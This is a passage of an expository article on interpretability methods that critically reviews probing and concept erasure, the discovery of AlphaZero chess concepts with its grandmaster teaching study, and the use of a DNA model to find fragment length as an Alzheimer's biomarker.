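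The complete collapse is partly due to INLP's repeated projections. In the artificial task, enough rounds destroyed the classifier even without a correlation. LEACE removes only one direction for a concept with two values, so it can't destroy everything in this way. But any method that stops linear probes from predicting the proxy must also make a correlated target harder for them to predict, because a probe that predicted the target perfectly would also predict the proxy better than chance.

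Kumar and colleagues suggest checking any eraser on a classifier known not to use the concept. If the classifier gets worse, the size of its decline shows roughly how much of the drop in an amnesic experiment could come from damage to other information. One could similarly check a test for information beyond a proxy by planting a target signal of known strength in the activations, with the same correlation to the proxy as the real target, and measuring how much of it a probe recovers after the erasure.

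## Features beyond existing human knowledge in chess and medicine

Researchers need labels for the target to condition on a proxy, cross the proxy with the target, or check what remains after erasing the proxy. They can't supply those labels when the target is something a model may have learned but people don't yet know. In this case, the proxies are the concepts people already have, and nobody has a complete list of them.

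Chess is a good place to test whether a model's features contain information beyond existing human knowledge, because programs have long played better than any human and people have written down much of what they know about the game.

### Known concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the network nevertheless represents human chess concepts.

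The researchers could label positions with chess concepts because programmers have turned many of these concepts into formulas. They took concepts such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more themselves. For each concept, they trained linear probes at every layer of AlphaZero and at many points in its training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

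McGrath and colleagues compared their probes of the trained network with three baselines: a probe on the raw position, a probe on a network with random weights, and a probe for random labels. For many concepts, all three baselines did poorly. The accuracy of the probes on the trained network rose sharply after about 32,000 training steps. It also rose with depth until about the tenth of 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues interpret these increases as a gain in usable information, since the position already determines every concept on their list.

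After the tenth layer, accuracy usually levelled off or fell. One proposed explanation is that the later layers either choose moves or compute features that aren't on the list. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar pattern in a different chess network. Concepts such as control of the centre could be decoded with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers but only 50–65% from deeper ones, which they describe as a drift towards "alien representations". The drop is weak evidence of unknown concepts, because a late layer may discard a concept once the network has used it, much as RoBERTa's late layers lose information about word identity.

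McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search looks further ahead during exchanges, while AlphaZero's network seems to do some looking ahead itself. AlphaZero's activations therefore contain information that the formula lacks, but this information is not beyond human knowledge, because any chess player knows to look for a queen that is about to be captured.

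### Concept vectors from AlphaZero's search

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts without starting from a list of human concepts. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, represented it as a direction in the activations, and looked for concepts that lead to a plan several moves long.

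The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. Selecting these positions favours what AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and some worse ones. Let $z_t^+$ be the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ the activation after $t$ moves of a worse one. Schut and colleagues look for the vector $v$ that solves

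$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

$\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and minimising it leaves most of them at zero. The inequalities need some positive margin in practice, because a vector of zeros satisfies them as written. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The method also adds worse lines that branch off from the preferred one at later moves, which narrows the set of possible vectors.

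This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver can find the best value, whereas contrast-consistent search sometimes gets stuck at a worse one. Schut and colleagues also tested the method on labelled concepts and report that it found good vectors from little data.

However, finding a vector is not evidence that a concept exists. For example, comparing a ten-position plan with five worse lines gives at most 50 inequalities, while an activation in layer 19 has 16,384 numbers. If the differences between activations are linearly independent, some vector satisfies every inequality, even if nothing connects the moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their vectors represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position, so they used two filters to remove these.

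### The teachability filter

The first filter tests whether another player can learn the concept from examples. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected "prototypes", other positions where the preferred line scores at least as high as a worse one at every step. The student was the most recent version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then measured how often the two agreed on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

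Any lessons from a stronger player might help, so other students were trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. These students improved less on the held-out prototypes, which suggests that students learn something from the prototypes that they don't learn from random positions.

But students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions, so part of the benefit must be general. Prototypes may be more instructive positions, perhaps because the plans in them matter more. A stricter baseline would train a student on the prototypes of a different concept. If that student improved just as much on the original concept, the vector would not have picked out a distinct unit of knowledge.

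### The novelty filter

The second filter tests whether a concept is specific to AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. For each set of activations, they used singular value decomposition to get a list of directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the activations they account for. If $u_i^h$ are the directions from human games and $u_i^a$ those from AlphaZero's games, the novelty score for the first $k$ directions is

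$$\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v^\top u_i^h)\,u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v^\top u_i^a)\,u_i^a \Big\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the error when rebuilding the concept vector from human games, and the second is the error when rebuilding it from AlphaZero's. For example, if $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $k = 1$, the leading human direction is $(1, 0)$ and AlphaZero's is $(0, 1)$, then the errors are 0.64 and 0.36, so the score is 0.28. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter, leaving under 2% of the original vectors.

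A positive score shows that AlphaZero's games represent the vector better than human games do, but people may still know the concept. For example, grandmasters know how to checkmate with a bishop and a knight, but their games rarely reach that endgame, so human games might reconstruct a direction for this technique badly. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero's games are longer than human ones, which could make many familiar endgame ideas look novel. The vectors also come from AlphaZero's games, which probably biases the comparison in their favour.

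The filter can also reject new concepts. If human games vary along two directions, those directions can perfectly reconstruct any mixture of the two, including one nobody has thought of. This matters because Schut and colleagues say the concepts they found often combine known ideas in unconventional ways.

Schut and colleagues have separate evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. They took 17,184 positions from each and counted how many dimensions the network's activations span. In layer 19, the activations span 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, about 5% fewer. The raw positions show no such gap (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans), so they conclude that a greater variety of positions isn't the cause. This doesn't quite follow, because the count for raw positions depends mostly on which pieces appear on which squares, and hardly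 on which of these placements occur together. The network's non-linear layers can turn unusual arrangements into extra dimensions, whether or not they reflect a new concept.

One could measure the filter's false-positive rate by running it on concepts people certainly have, such as the more than one hundred defined by the formulas McGrath and colleagues used. One could also run a placebo test like Braun's, deriving vectors from one group of grandmasters' games and scoring them against another group's games. Any vector that passed the filter would be a false positive, since it came from human play.

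A researcher could still measure conditional gain by choosing a target that has a value, such as AlphaZero's own estimate of the outcome. McGrath and colleagues predicted this estimate from six Stockfish concepts, including material, mobility and king safety. A researcher could add the score along a new vector as another predictor and measure how much the prediction improves. It would probably improve somewhat even if the vector represented a familiar concept, because Stockfish's formulas are noisy measures of what players know. Schut and colleagues compared their vectors with labelled concepts to interpret the vectors, not to filter them.

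### Teaching four grandmasters

For the final test, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and assigned each a different set of three or four concepts. In three phases, the grandmasters solved four puzzles per concept, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, and assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

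| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth change as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.)

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so a later queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose now works. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

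Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, as Schut and colleagues say, but using it here to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice is unusual. A grandmaster who misses the move may therefore know all the ideas involved but not see that they apply. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that humans have stronger prior assumptions than AlphaZero about which concepts matter in which positions. Learning from AlphaZero when familiar ideas apply would still be useful, but this is a weaker claim than that AlphaZero has concepts humans lack.

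The improvement is also less certain than the reported standard error implies. Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Because the number of solved puzzles can only change by whole numbers, these counts require a standard error of at least about 0.32. That puts the average at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still fairly good evidence of improvement. A sign test, which ignores the size of the changes, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.055.

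More seriously, the study describes no comparison group, so the grandmasters might have improved because they had warmed up, or because AlphaZero's solutions taught them to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, raise the second possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. Assigning puzzles to phases at random guards against a systematic difference in difficulty but not against either effect.

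Each grandmaster could have served as their own control by studying solutions for only half of their concepts and then solving new puzzles for all of them. If scores rose as much on the untaught concepts as on the taught ones, the gain would be general. Such a study would need more puzzles, because with about 26 test puzzles in each half, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 35 percentage points, and the whole improvement was 22 points.

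### Fragment length as a marker for Alzheimer's disease

Part of this problem is easier in medicine, because patients have a diagnosis even when nobody knows which feature predicts it. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a search for such a feature in Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from Prima Mente. Pleiades was trained on human DNA sequences and methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active.

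Prima Mente used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from the short fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. It trained a classifier on the model's representations of fragments from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

Goodfire first trained probes on the representations and found that they encoded both a fragment's methylation and its length. The probes didn't show which of the two the classifier used, so Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder and traced the classifier's decisions back to individual features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation but not to fragment length, although cancer researchers already used fragment length for early detection.

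Unlike AlphaZero's concept vectors, this feature has a simple name, and a laboratory can measure it without the model. Goodfire could therefore test it by building a simple predictor from it. Goodfire calculated seven statistics, such as the median length and the share of very short fragments, for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It then resampled the training cohort 100 times, kept the 11 candidates that proved useful in at least 90 of the samples, and fitted a logistic regression using them.

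It then built classifiers in the same way from two known kinds of marker: methylation statistics and estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. These are the results for a separate cohort of 25 people:

| Features | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
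| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length still predicted the disease in the new cohort, with an AUROC of 0.78 and a large conditional gain of 0.29 over either known marker. But the cohort had only 25 people. If about half of them had the disease, chance alone gives the AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.12, so 0.78 is about 2.4 standard deviations above guessing. A test of this size reliably detects only a true AUROC of about 0.79 or more, so the low scores for methylation and cell type are weak evidence that those markers don't work.

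The separate cohort also makes it unlikely that a quirk of the first study explains the result, because the two cohorts differed in age, in how doctors made the diagnosis and possibly in how laboratories handled the blood. A confounder present in both cohorts could still explain it. For example, if people with Alzheimer's disease tend to have another condition that breaks DNA into shorter pieces, fragment length would predict the diagnosis without being part of the disease. Goodfire acknowledges that its method can't distinguish disease biology from such confounders or from artefacts of data collection. However, it found that the final classifier performed at chance on Parkinson's disease (0.51), which counts against the classifier detecting neurodegeneration in general.

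The choice of known markers also limits the claim. Both come from DNA in the blood, while the leading blood tests for Alzheimer's disease measure proteins. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports that combining the full model with protein markers gave state-of-the-art results, so the model seems to add information to those markers. To test whether fragment length is what it adds, one could add the 11 length features to a protein test in the same people.

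It is also unclear how much the model's internals contributed to the discovery. Fragment length was already an established marker in cancer research, so someone could have tested it in Alzheimer's disease without examining Pleiades's internals. Goodfire makes the modest claim that interpretability helped it decide which of many possible signals to test first. It says validation in larger cohorts is under way. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time. Those studies could show whether fragment lengths change before symptoms appear.
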